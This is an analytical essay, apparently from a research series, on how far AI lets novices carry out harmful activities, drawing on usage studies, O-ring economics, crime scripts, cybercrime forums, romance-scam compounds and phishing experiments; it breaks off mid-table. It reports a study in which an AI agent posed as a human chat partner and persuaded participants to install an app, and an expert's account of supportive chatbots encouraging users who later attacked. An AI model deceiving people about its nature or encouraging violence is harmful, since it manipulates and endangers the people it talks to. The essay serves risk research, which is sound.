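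Anthropic's study of its coding agent is a large but imperfect test of how much beginners can do with it. It covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that particular task, from novice to expert. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they know exactly which rules the script must enforce, while a senior engineer asking a first question about a new language counts as a beginner.

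| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, with hard evidence such as passed tests | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Sessions in trouble that end abandoned | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the gain from knowing the subject came between novice and intermediate, so a working grasp was nearly as good as mastery. A background in programming mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. For misuse, this suggests that people who might all count as novices would benefit unequally from an agent. Someone who understands an activity well but can't program may gain a great deal, while someone who understands neither will gain less and give up more often when something goes wrong.

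Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, value and month, but did not assign people to tasks at random. Claude also judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. A user who spells out what a finished result looks like will seem more expert and also leave clearer evidence of success, so some of the gap may come from the method.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a much smaller study, suggests how the gap arises. It observed 12 novices and eight experts working with data. Experts tended to explore the data first, break the work down and steer the AI, while novices tended to paste in the task and approve the output. Seven of the novices left more to the AI than they had said they would, and none left less. Novices' accounts of how much they rely on AI may therefore be unreliable, though 12 people are too few to be sure.

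Novices can also improve. In its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that conversations succeeded about five percentage points more often for people who had signed up at least six months earlier than for newer users. Comparing people on the same narrow tasks reduced the gap to about three points. The longer-term users may have learned by practice, or people who got nothing from Claude may have stopped using it.

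### Predictions for four harmful activities

If these findings hold for misuse, AI should help first with tasks that are digital, have many recorded examples and are easy to retry. It should help later with tasks that require a person to act in the physical world, persuade an audience or judge an unfamiliar situation. Novices should gain most on tasks where they can judge the output themselves. The predictions below compare people using AI with similar people using ordinary tools, and each includes a result that would count against it.

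| Activity | AI takes over early | AI takes over late | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | Writing, translation, conversation | Moving the money | Established groups gain more in total than newcomers | Many newcomers complete whole frauds alone |
| Malware and intrusion | Writing and fixing code | Judgement in unfamiliar systems | Skilled people gain first; novices follow as agents improve | Novices with agents match experts across whole operations |
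| Biology | Finding and explaining information | Hands-on laboratory work | Novices gain much more on written tests than at the bench | Equally large gains at the bench |
| Influence operations | Producing text and images | Winning attention and trust | Output grows much faster than audiences | Newcomers regularly reach large real audiences |

The malware row is the least demanding test, because the forum study by Hughes and colleagues already found that AI mostly helped experienced users. It may also be the first row to go out of date, because code is easy to run and check, so an agent can find and correct many of the mistakes that a novice would miss.

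## Why one remaining hard step can still stop a novice

Each of the four predictions above leaves the novice with at least one hard task. How much that matters depends on whether the novice can skip it. If a harmful activity requires every step to succeed, failing at one step means failing at the whole activity, so it can stay out of a novice's reach even after AI has made most of the steps easy.

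### When every step has to work

The standard model of such activities comes from the economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. It takes its name from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one of them, the rubber O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. Leaving aside the number of workers and their equipment, the formula is:

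expected value = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × value if every task goes perfectly

Each q is a worker's skill at one task, defined as the average share of the product's full value that remains when this worker does the task. A q of 0.95 can describe someone who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise ruins the product, or someone who always takes 5% off its value. The difference may not matter to a manufacturer, but it can matter a lot for harmful activities, because a one-in-twenty chance of a catastrophe calls for different precautions than a certain incident one-twentieth as bad. In the examples below, q is the chance that a step succeeds.

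Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't stand in for one good one. Garett Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* adds jobs in which two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent one. Distributing propaganda leaflets is one of these jobs because it needs many people, but the O-ring model fits picking a lock, which needs someone who knows how.

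### Ten times as likely and still unlikely

Suppose an activity has five steps, all of which must succeed, and success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at another. A novice with a 50% chance at each step completes the activity about 3% of the time. If AI raises the chance to 90% on four of the steps but doesn't help with the fifth, the novice succeeds about 33% of the time.

A second novice has the same chances at four steps but only a 2% chance at the fifth. The same help raises this person's chance of completing all five from 0.1% to 1.3%. An expert improves slightly at every step.

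| | Chance at each step, without → with AI | Whole activity, without AI | Whole activity, with AI | Ratio | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First novice | four at 0.5 → 0.9, one stays at 0.5 | 3.1% | 32.8% | 10.5 | 29.7 |
| Second novice | four at 0.5 → 0.9, one stays at 0.02 | 0.125% | 1.31% | 10.5 | 1.2 |
| Expert | five at 0.95 → 0.97 | 77.4% | 85.9% | 1.1 | 8.5 |

The fifth step is equally hard before and after, so it cancels out and both novices have the same ratio, (0.9/0.5)⁴. By the ratio U that Vaccaro and colleagues propose, AI helps the two novices equally and the expert hardly at all. But in percentage points, the expert gains about seven times as much as the second novice.

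You can't tell from the ratio alone whether the novice now often succeeds or still nearly always fails. But even if the hard step stops almost every novice, the total number of successes may not be low when many people try. If 8,000 people like the second novice each tried once, the expected number of successes would rise from 10 to 105. That might be tolerable for petty theft, but not for a weapon that could kill thousands.

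Help with the four easier steps also makes the fifth more important. Without AI, raising the chance of success at the fifth step from 0.02 to 0.5 would raise the second novice's overall chance from 0.1% to 3%. With AI, it would raise it from 1.3% to 33%. Anything that makes this improvement, such as a skilled partner or a bought service, therefore adds about ten times as many successes with AI as without it. For the same reason, firms with excellent staff in Kremer's model bid the most for one more excellent worker.

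### Weak links on both sides

The economist Charles Jones has developed a related argument about economic growth, which looks at how much of each task gets done instead of whether it succeeds. In Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), a simple version of total output is:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

Yᵢ is the amount of task i, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is one half, the formula reduces to Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + … + 1/Yₙ). With four tasks at 10 units and a fifth at 1, output is 0.71. If AI makes the first four tasks ten times as productive, output rises to only 0.96, and no amount of them can raise it above 1, the amount of the fifth task.

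Steps that AI has not automated can greatly limit growth across a whole economy. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth explodes only when automation reaches the last weak links.

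The O-ring formula describes whether a newcomer's attempt at misuse succeeds, so it applies when AI opens up misuse to new people. The weak-link formula applies when AI speeds up established offenders, because it describes how much they can get done. Once AI has automated an expert's easy tasks, the harder ones may soon limit their output.

Victims have weak links too. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damage to one link in a chain can be very harmful. His example is a bad actor who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. An attacker needs to break only one part of a bank that the rest depends on, but that may take several steps, all of which must succeed. The attacker's own weak links therefore reduce the chance of a successful attack,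 even though the victim's mostly increase the damage it would do.

### Second tries and spare time

The novices above had one attempt each. If they can keep trying, a 1.3% chance per attempt with AI means they would need about 76 attempts on average to succeed, compared with 800 without AI. At one attempt a weekend, success would take about a year and a half with AI, instead of fifteen years.

Repeating only the failed step takes much less work. Thirty-five independent tries at a step with a 0.02 chance of success give even odds of at least one success, which would give the second novice the same chance as the first. But an offender can't try again if the police arrest them after the first mistake.

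The position of the hard step also matters, because a late mistake destroys more work than an early one. The best workers therefore do the last stages. Kremer gives the example of Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands if the rest was acceptable. A novice who fails at a hard last step may have to repeat everything before it. AI reduces the effort of repeating those earlier steps, which helps the novice even though the hard step itself is no easier.

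AI can also help indirectly with a step it cannot do, by freeing time for it. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among tasks whose qualities are multiplied together. In Imas's worked example, from *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a worker with h hours and n tasks spends h/n hours on each. Once machines do k of the tasks, the worker spends h/(n − k) hours on each of the others.

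Suppose the second novice has ten hours a week, or two for each of the five steps. If AI takes over four steps completely, the novice can spend all ten hours on the fifth. Quality in the model is proportional to time, so the chance of success at that step would rise from 0.02 to 0.10. If AI has a 0.9 chance of success at each of the other four, the chance of completing all five would be 6.6% instead of 1.3%.

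Assuming that extra time improves the remaining step is probably too generous to someone who has no idea how to do it. A beginner may sound much the same after ten hours of unguided violin practice as after two. Experts know better how to use spare time. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes a lawyer who no longer reviews documents and can take greater care over strategy. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the share of tasks exposed to AI matters less than where the bottlenecks are and how workers reallocate their time around them.

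### Finding the steps, and ways round them

Applying any of this to a real offence requires a list of its steps. Criminologists make these lists using a method called a crime script. *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (Cornish, 1994) borrowed the idea from cognitive science, where the standard example was a restaurant meal. People know to enter, wait for a table, order, eat, pay and leave. The script also includes roles, props and locations, and has variants for places such as fast-food restaurants and cafeterias.

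Cornish similarly divides professional car theft into theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal. Someone who can steal a car may not know how to sell it. Such scripts are meant to help prevent crime, because each step is a point where someone could make the crime harder, riskier or less rewarding without first identifying the offender. A script can also show which steps AI might help with and which it would leave to the offender.

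Cornish notes that a crime takes practice as well as knowledge of the steps, and that it can stall for lack of an opportunity, a partner or a car.

A crime script does not give the chance of success at each step, so in practice this has to come from data or expert estimates. Scripts based on interviews with offenders may also understate how often beginners give up early, because those who do are less likely to be interviewed.

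Ekblom and Gill (2015) note in *Rewriting the Script* that ten decision points with three options each produce nearly 60,000 versions of a single script, and they question whether something so variable is still a script rather than a field of improvisations. Any of these options could be a way round a hard step. If the second novice finds a cruder substitute for the fifth step that works 30% of the time, the chance of completing the whole task with AI rises from 1.3% to about 20%. The difficulty of a step therefore depends on the easiest acceptable way to do it, and a test that prescribes one difficult method will make the activity look safer than it is.

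The number of versions can also exaggerate an offender's freedom, since every version may depend on the same step. Ekblom and Gill use the term "pinch points" for places where prevention can act, and their examples include obtaining a false identity before the crime and selling the loot afterward. AI may suggest versions that a novice hadn't thought of, but the novice must then pick the good ideas from a plausible list, as the Kenyan shopkeepers had to.

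### Steps that succeed or fail together

Multiplying the steps' chances of success is correct only if the steps are independent. They often aren't, because someone who is good at one step tends to be good at related ones. In an extreme case, half of all novices can do all five steps and the other half can do none. Each step then has a 50% success rate, and so does the whole activity, whereas multiplying would give about 3%.

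If AI raises success on four of the steps to 90% and leaves the fifth unchanged, overall success stays at 50%, because everyone who can do the fifth step could already do the other four. If success on each step were instead independent, the same gains would multiply overall success by 10.5. Average scores on each step cannot show which of these has happened.

Real groups fall somewhere between these cases. But however the steps are correlated, people like the second novice will complete the whole activity at most 2% of the time, because that is their success rate on the hardest step.

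Correlation also affects how much retrying helps. If a 3% success rate means that everyone has a 3% chance on each attempt, retrying improves everyone's odds. It doesn't help if the same rate means that three people in a hundred always succeed and the others never will.

*Workflows and Automation* also analyses jobs in which doing one task makes a worker better at related tasks. Automating the first few of these tasks adds little or nothing to output, because workers still do some of them themselves to stay good at the others. Automating the remaining tasks adds more. A novice who leaves all the easy steps to AI may similarly miss the practice that would have prepared them for the hard one.

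### Handing over the whole chain

An assistant improves the novice's chance of success at particular steps, so the novice's weakest step still limits the whole task. An agent can carry out the steps itself. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model this difference in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. They call a step augmented if AI does it and a person reviews the result, and automated if the result goes straight into the next AI step. An AI chain is several consecutive AI steps with one human check at the end.

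Their example is a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. AI can do the middle three steps as a chain, which leaves the data scientist to request and check the report. The time a person can expect to spend on a chain is:

expected time = t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Here t is the time it takes to request and check the final output once, and each q is the AI's chance of completing a step. The person repeats the request until the result is right. The person's skill at the hidden steps is not in the formula. A longer chain leads to more failed attempts, but each check takes the same amount of time.

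If a check takes an hour and AI has a 0.9 chance of success at each of five steps, the user can expect to spend 1.7 hours checking. If AI has only a 0.02 chance at the fifth step, the expected time rises to 76 hours. When a novice delegates every step, they are limited by AI's weakest step instead of their own. Once AI has a reasonable chance at every step, the novice needs only a goal and a way to recognise success. In Autor and Thompson's model, this is the point at which machines can do the hardest task and everyone qualifies for the work.

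Judging whether a result is good can still require skill. *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (2025), an earlier draft by Demirer, Horton and colleagues, mentions the music producer Rick Rubin, who says he has no technical ability and that artists value his confidence in his own taste. People can direct work they could not do themselves if they can tell a good result from a bad one. If the only way to test a harmful product is to use it, a misjudgement may end the attempt permanently.

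Delegation works best when the steps that suit AI come one after another. Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing, in which research, slides and examples form one block of preparation, with tutoring, in which similar work is repeatedly interrupted by the need to respond to a student. An AI agent would likewise help less with a harmful activity that repeatedly requires the user to work by hand or deal with a wary stranger than with one done entirely on a computer.

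There is some evidence for this from lawful work. Demirer and colleagues combined job descriptions with human ratings of AI exposure and data on how people use Claude, and found that the steps AI carries out tend to be adjacent. Among occupations with the same share of exposed steps, AI carried out fewer steps where the exposed steps were more scattered. The order of steps in each occupation came from a language model, not from watching people work, so the results are better evidence for the general pattern than for any claim about a particular job.

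The chain model also predicts sudden changes. Better AI may make little difference until it is reliable enough for users to delegate a longer chain of steps. With 20 independent steps, an agent that succeeds at each one 90% of the time completes the whole chain 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it does so 82% of the time. An agent could get from 90% to 99% with the same first-try success rate if it can detect its own failures and make one independent second attempt at each failed step. A novice who fails with one system might therefore succeed with the next, even if both do about equally well on their first try at each step.

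## Why being able to do harm does not mean doing it

A novice who spends every weekend for a year and a half completing a harmful activity must want the result badly. Predicting misuse therefore requires knowing something about why people offend, as well as how many people are able to.

### When crime pays better than work

Economists usually start from a model that Gary Becker first published in 1968 and that reappears in Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974). A person offends if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. In Becker's view, criminals need not have unusual motives, because their costs and benefits may simply differ from other people's. The expected utility of an offence is:

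EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the chance of conviction, f is the punishment expressed in money, and Y is the income from the offence, including psychological rewards. U converts income into utility. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, the formula reduces to Y − pf, the income minus the expected punishment.

Skill has no separate symbol here, but it affects Y. In an invented example, a fraud takes a month of evenings and brings in $5,000 if it works. A novice with a 4% chance of success expects to make $200, but a 1% chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $20,000 cancels that out. An evening job would pay $600 over the same month. If AI raises the chance of success to 20%, the fraud is worth $1,000 − $200 = $800, which is more than the job pays.

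When the chance of success rises, the chance of conviction and the takings can change too. If the novice is careless and the chance of conviction rises to 3%, the fraud is worth only $400. It is also worth $400 if victims become warier and the takings fall to $3,000. In both cases the job pays better than the fraud, even though the novice is five times as likely to succeed at the fraud as before.

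Skill also affects what a person can earn lawfully. In the model in Lochner's *Education, Work, and Crime* (2004), skill raises the wages that people give up while they commit crimes or sit in prison, which discourages crime. But skill can also make crime more profitable, and Lochner assumes that it does so for forgery, fraud and embezzlement but not for street crimes such as theft and drug dealing. Education should then reduce street crime more than white-collar crime, and US survey and arrest data are broadly consistent with this.

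Until now, people who could carry out a complicated fraud often had skills that an employer would pay for. If AI supplies the skill, the fraud becomes available to people who have less to lose. AI may also leave skilled people with less to lose. Hughes and colleagues found many complaints in 2026 forum posts that freelance software work was becoming scarce and prices were falling. Programmers who lose lawful work may be more likely to start offending than beginners who get access to a chatbot.

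### Paying for the missing skill

In cybercrime, a novice can often hire help. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, describes a criminal market in which offenders buy tools, access or labour from specialists. This market moved from selling tools to selling services. Offenders had to learn to use the tools they bought, but they need no technical skill to use a service because the seller does the work.

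People may still pay for help using a free tool. When Zeus, a malware program for stealing banking credentials, leaked to the public, many people found it too hard to use, and others earned money by setting it up for them. An AI system that only provides code is a bit like the leaked program, but one that also gets the code running competes with the people who sold that help.

The right baseline for much cybercrime is therefore a novice who pays for services. Suppose a novice succeeds 1% of the time alone, 20% of the time with $300 of bought services, and 25% of the time with AI. The uplift ratio U is 25 against the unaided novice but only 1.25 against the paying one, for whom AI mainly saves $300. AI could still open up the activity to people who don't have the money or don't know which sellers to trust. Sellers often cheat their customers, so a fair baseline has to include purchases that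 go wrong.

News reports probably make it seem natural to measure AI's effect against what a novice could do without help. Collier and Clayton (2022) observe in *A “sophisticated attack”?* that almost every cybercrime is reported as sophisticated, even very ordinary ones. Anyone who believes these reports will overestimate the skill offenders needed before AI, and so overestimate what AI changes.

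Few offenders seem to cover every step themselves. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark-web forum, and sorted them into six stages, from technical preparation to laundering the proceeds. Of 50,761 accounts, 71.6% posted in only one stage, while the 8.8% that posted in three or more wrote almost half of the content. This is consistent with specialists trading with each other, but one person can have several accounts, and someone who only posts about stolen cards may also do the other steps without discussing them.

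### Crime as dull work

Collier and colleagues also interviewed people who ran services that knock websites offline for a fee, and found that most of the work was tedious support and maintenance, such as keeping servers running and dealing with complaints. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a post about the same research, adds that people leave cybercrime far more often through burnout than through the justice system.

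In Becker's terms, boredom lowers Y. If AI took over the dull work, people might stay in crime for longer, which would increase the number of active offenders without making anyone newly capable:

active offenders = new offenders per year × average years active

If 100 people start each year, 200 are active at any time if each lasts two years, and 300 if each lasts three. Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of using AI agents for this kind of work up to the end of 2025, and some in the first half of 2026.

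Making an activity easier can also remove a reason for doing it. A person who hacks to earn other hackers' respect gains little from a tool that does the hacking for them. Hughes and colleagues found that many newcomers to hacking forums wanted company and an identity as much as knowledge, and had little interest in talking to a chatbot instead. Members of programming forums still looked down on AI-written code in 2026.

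### "Vibercrime" and disappointing profits

Hughes and colleagues coined terms for two ways AI might change cybercrime. The first, "vibercrime", is named after "vibe coding", in which people program by describing what they want. In this scenario, coding assistants let more people commit cybercrime and make skilled offenders somewhat more productive, but the business stays much the same. At the other extreme is the "Stand-Alone Complex", in which one person can buy a ready-made automated system that does the work of a criminal gang. They found traces of both, mostly in low-profit schemes that offenders had already automated.

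Interest in using AI for crime often led only to talk. Chatbots advertised specifically for crime attracted many requests for free access, but the researchers found no significant evidence of beginners succeeding with them. In 2026, people commonly posted that they had finished an AI-assisted project, then complained that it made no money. Some romance scammers reported losing victims who turned to chatbots for companionship instead. AI may raise earnings for the first people to use it, then lower everyone's earnings once competitors have it too.

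Low average earnings won't keep everyone out of crime. Becker points out that if offenders enjoy risk, those at the margin will accept less from crime than they could earn in safer lawful work. One forum user guessed that 4,995 out of 5,000 people who tried to copy a scheme built around an AI-generated influencer would fail. Those odds may discourage a cautious person but attract someone who expects to be among the five who succeed.

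The Dread study also suggests that offenders use AI less in the last two stages, execution and extraction, where they deal with banks and launder money. Only 8 of more than 1,000 AI-related events came from these stages. They account for just under 5% of all posts and comments, so one would expect about 50 events if AI were equally common at every stage. But people may discuss laundering more discreetly than other topics.

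### The case for many new offenders

People who work against online abuse are more worried. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on day-long workshops held between March 2024 and January 2025 with 43 experts on scams, child safety, elections, harassment and violent extremism. Experts in all five fields were concerned that AI lets less skilled people cause harm. One scam expert expected more individual fraudsters, including people who had never considered fraud until it became so easy.

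These experts see harm that forum researchers miss, but they mostly see the attacks, not how many people are behind them. They also described single operators who can run many conversations at once, which would raise the volume of scams without any new scammers. The number of accounts AI companies ban doesn't show how many people are involved either, since one person can open several. The workshops covered expectations as well as experience, and the scam expert's remark was a prediction.

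Their clearest example of opening up is apps that teenagers have used to make fake nude images of real people. Making such an image used to take photo-editing software, expertise and time. The app does the only hard step, and the user doesn't have to launder money or persuade a stranger. Spite and curiosity are also much more common than the wish to run a fraud business. Hughes and colleagues, who otherwise tell policymakers not to panic, consider AI-assisted harassment more urgent than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime.

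Sanabria (2026) argues in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* that companies have long been safe from hacking mainly because there were too few attackers. The essay's evidence is the 2016 breach of Uber. Two criminals hired a programmer, whose script found more than 100,000 working logins. They used one against Uber and had time to use only one more before the police arrested them. Sanabria reasons that if AI provides more attackers, an ordinary company with poor security can no longer count on being overlooked.

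The two criminals in the Uber case bought the skill they lacked and then ran out of time, so the case doesn't quite show a shortage of skill. AI could have sped up their work, letting them use more of the logins. But Sanabria is probably right that poorly secured companies are plentiful. If so, new hackers add to the harm without taking targets from existing ones, whereas new romance scammers compete for the same lonely people.

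Research by the consulting firm NorForge gives Sanabria better evidence that AI opens up hacking to unskilled people. NorForge observed offenders who knew almost nothing about hacking and left nearly everything to an AI agent. About 90% of the attacks failed, but some companies did lose data, and each successful attack cost the attackers around $50. The forum data could easily miss such offenders, and their number is unknown. NorForge could observe the ones it found only because they had left their own AI systems open to anyone on the internet, including the police.

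### Why mass violence is different

Many people want more money, but very few want to kill large numbers of strangers. Take a population of ten million, again with invented figures, and suppose for simplicity that everyone who has both the motive and the ability acts once and succeeds.

| | Fraud | Mass-casualty attack |
|---|---|---|
| People with the motive | 100,000 | 10 |
| Share of them who are able, without → with AI | 10% → 20% | 0.1% → 1% |
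| Expected offenders, without → with AI | 10,000 → 20,000 | 0.01 → 0.1 |
| Harm per offender | $1,000 | 1,000 deaths |
| Expected extra harm | $10 million | 90 deaths |

In this example, AI creates 10,000 fraudsters and, on average, less than a tenth of an attacker, but most people would consider the attacker the greater problem. Police and banks would notice if the number of fraudsters doubled. But even with AI, there is a 90% chance that none of the ten people with a motive for mass violence is able to act on it, so years without an attack would be little evidence of whether the risk had risen tenfold.

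The estimate depends heavily on the figure of ten, which is uncertain. It also assumes that ability is unrelated to motive. If people who want to commit mass murder are worse than average at long, careful projects, fewer than 1% of them will be able to do it. AI might help these people most, by planning and persisting for them.

Becker's model offers less guidance in these cases because the gain from the crime (Y) is mostly psychological. A better-paid job doesn't compete with that gain, and punishment does little to deter someone who expects to die. The chance that the police intervene beforehand still matters a great deal.

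Paying for help is also harder. Collier and colleagues found that administrators of criminal markets enforce rules, partly from conviction and partly to avoid police attention. An administrator may accept cannabis but refuse bomb-making material, and one had banned three sellers in a single evening for offering fentanyl or a stronger related opioid. Such rules don't stop every sale, but they make a novice working alone or with a few trusted accomplices a better baseline for someone who plans a massacre than the usual criminal market.

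AI could also affect motive, which most forecasts treat as fixed. In workshops run by Kelley and colleagues, an extremism expert described chatbots, meant to be supportive, that had encouraged users who later carried out attacks. The expert gave no figures, but so few people have the motive that even a few more would matter.

### From a deskilling forecast to a misuse forecast

Suppose a study shows that AI would let a million more people complete a certain fraud. To predict how many frauds will follow, a forecaster still has to estimate how many of the million would want to commit one. People seldom admit in surveys that they would want to commit fraud, so the best guide may be what happened when earlier tools made similar crimes easier.

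Forecasters should estimate the payoff from what offenders earn once many others have the same AI and victims have learned to expect its use. Estimates based on the first users' profits will usually be too high. For crimes without a financial motive, forecasters need to know what the offender hopes to achieve and whether the easier version of the crime would achieve it.

AI could raise or lower the risk of arrest. It may help offenders hide, but a chatbot company can see what its users ask for, and Hughes and colleagues note that police could use this. A study summarised by Schneier (2026) in *How Hackers Are Thinking About AI* found that offenders worry about how AI affects their own security. If this worry keeps cautious offenders away from AI, those who do use it may be easier to catch than offenders in general.

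Finally, the forecast has to allow for substitutes. If 900,000 of the million could already have bought the missing skill, AI opens up the fraud to only 100,000. Prices can help show how good the substitutes are. For example, Hughes and colleagues suggest that the price of AI-made abusive images could indicate how well safeguards keep customers from making the images themselves. Some of the new fraudsters will also have switched from another crime, since Becker's model counts income from other offences among a person's alternatives. Total crime would then rise by less than fraud, and harm could fall if the crimes they gave up were worse.

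## Scams: automating the conversation

Romance-baiting scams are a good first test of the predictions because most of the work is conversation. The scammer poses as a friend or romantic partner for weeks or months, then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. If AI takes over writing, translation and chat early, it should do so here. Established groups were still predicted to gain more in total than newcomers, since someone has to collect and move the money.

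### Inside the compounds

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of these scams between 2022 and 2025, mainly about compounds in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 were more senior people, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the sample isn't random.

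Insiders described a fraud in three stages, which the study calls hook, line and sinker. In the hook, workers message large numbers of strangers and drop those who have little money or seem doubtful. In the line, they build trust through daily messages under an invented identity. Once the victim trusts them, the workers have to hand the conversation to a senior operator. In the sinker, this operator gets the victim to invest, shows them fake profits and presses for more until the victim runs out of money or gives up.

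The study's best-known figure is that 87% of scam labour is systematized conversation that AI could readily take over. It comes from one division in Myanmar with about 300 people, of whom 87% worked on the hook and the line. The other 13% handled the sinker, management, money laundering and technical systems. The researchers judged that AI could do the work of the 87%, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that work AI was doing.

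Much of this conversation needed little skill even before AI. The compounds trained people with no experience, using playbooks and dialogue to copy and paste. From late 2024 the researchers asked specifically about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed in that period reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used it for tasks the scripts handled badly: polishing their drafts, translating messages and writing replies that fitted the conversation so far. Fewer than 35% described more ambitious experiments, such as one worker using AI to keep several conversations going at once.

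None of the insiders reported that AI ran the whole trust-building stage. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than using AI through an API. That comparison is at least a year old, and AI has become cheaper since.

The syndicates kept their most skilled people for the sinker, the last stage of the scam. It is short, but a mistake can waste weeks of work. In Kremer's model, the best workers do the last stage for the same reason. The senior operator has to improvise, notice how the victim feels and respond when they resist. Insiders considered this too important to leave to AI. Their caution is evidence of what the syndicates were willing to risk, but AI may have been able to do more than they trusted it with.

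### A week with two strangers

To test whether AI could handle the trust-building stage alone, Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers, mostly from a university community. After a small pilot, 32 people enrolled and 22 finished. Each participant texted two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. Participants believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed.

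On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten people (46%) complied when the AI agent asked, and four (18%) complied when the human partners did. Participants also sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages and gave it higher trust scores, and one described it as a very good listener.

A gap of six people is suggestive at best. If the partners had been equally persuasive, chance would produce a gap at least this large between 3% and 18% of the time, depending on how many of the four people who complied with the human partners also complied with the AI. The requests also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, each with its own pretext.

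The human partners were also less skilled than real scammers. They were recruited from a university, had six hours of training, and chatted as part of their normal work duties. Gressel and colleagues point out that these recruits lacked both months of practice and the desperation of people in forced labour. An experienced scammer might have matched or beaten the AI.

Participants risked much less by installing an app than they would have by sending someone their savings. They knew they were in a study, and their partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team. Participants also had to keep chatting, whereas many real targets stop replying early.

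When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly picked which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight, because nearly all of those who had briefly been suspicious during the week had decided that their partner was human. Some may have had stronger doubts than they admitted. Either way, they had rated their trust before they learned that one partner was an AI.

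The experiment makes it plausible that AI can replace a briefly trained person in the line stage, at least for a week. But it compared AI with people rather than comparing novices with and without AI, so it can't show how much AI helps a novice. It also didn't test whether a novice could complete the fraud.

### Cheaper labour or new scammers?

If AI did all the hook and line work in the Myanmar division, about 40 people could run a fraud that used to take 300. In Autor and Thompson's model, this is automation that leaves the hardest task to people, so it makes the senior operators more productive without qualifying the people below them. A low-level worker replaced by a chatbot would still not know how to extract or launder the money.

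The most likely newcomers may therefore be former insiders. Someone who can already handle the sinker and the laundering, but can't house and control 260 workers, could use AI to start a small operation. AI would then have made the fraud possible for an experienced person rather than a novice.

A real novice could buy some of the missing parts from specialists. One trafficking survivor had heard that a copy of a fake investment website cost little more than $200. But the novice would still have to persuade a hesitant victim to pay again and then move the money without losing it or getting caught.

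OpenAI's investigations give some idea of what happened after the interviews. Its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) described a network that was probably working in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. The network ran romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time. Its members used ChatGPT to create false identities, translate messages and make images of forged documents.

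The network also used the chatbot to draft staff announcements and keep records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions. Some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. The network also made job advertisements for "chatters", offering flights, meals and accommodation. It was evidently still recruiting people to hold conversations, even though it had a chatbot that could write them.

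Another Cambodian operation had gone further with automation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described a fake dating service aimed at men in Indonesia. Social media ads led them to an AI chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist. Human workers, who also used AI, then took over some of the conversation and pressed the men for increasingly large payments. The operation had separate departments for finding leads, receiving them and supervising the work.

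OpenAI thinks the advertisements were an important reason the dating scam attracted people. A novice with the same chatbot would have to pay for advertisements or find victims some other way. OpenAI believes the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but that estimate relies on the scammers' own messages. It thinks the Poipet network may also have dealt with hundreds of targets, but does not know how much they lost.

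These cases fit OpenAI's observation in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that offenders repeatedly added AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it. However, OpenAI can describe only the offenders it detects, and a network with many linked accounts, shared scripts and staff records is probably easier to detect than one person who asks for help with a few messages. The cases therefore show that organised groups use AI heavily, but are weak evidence that lone beginners don't.

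### Thousands of tailored emails

Phishing emails, which try to get the recipient to click a link or reveal a password, can be tested in much larger experiments. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 7,741 email addresses at a university as part of its security training. The study compared generic emails with ones tailored to the recipient from public information. A senior security researcher wrote tailored emails for 100 people, spending seven minutes on each, and an AI system wrote them for 3,310.

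| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
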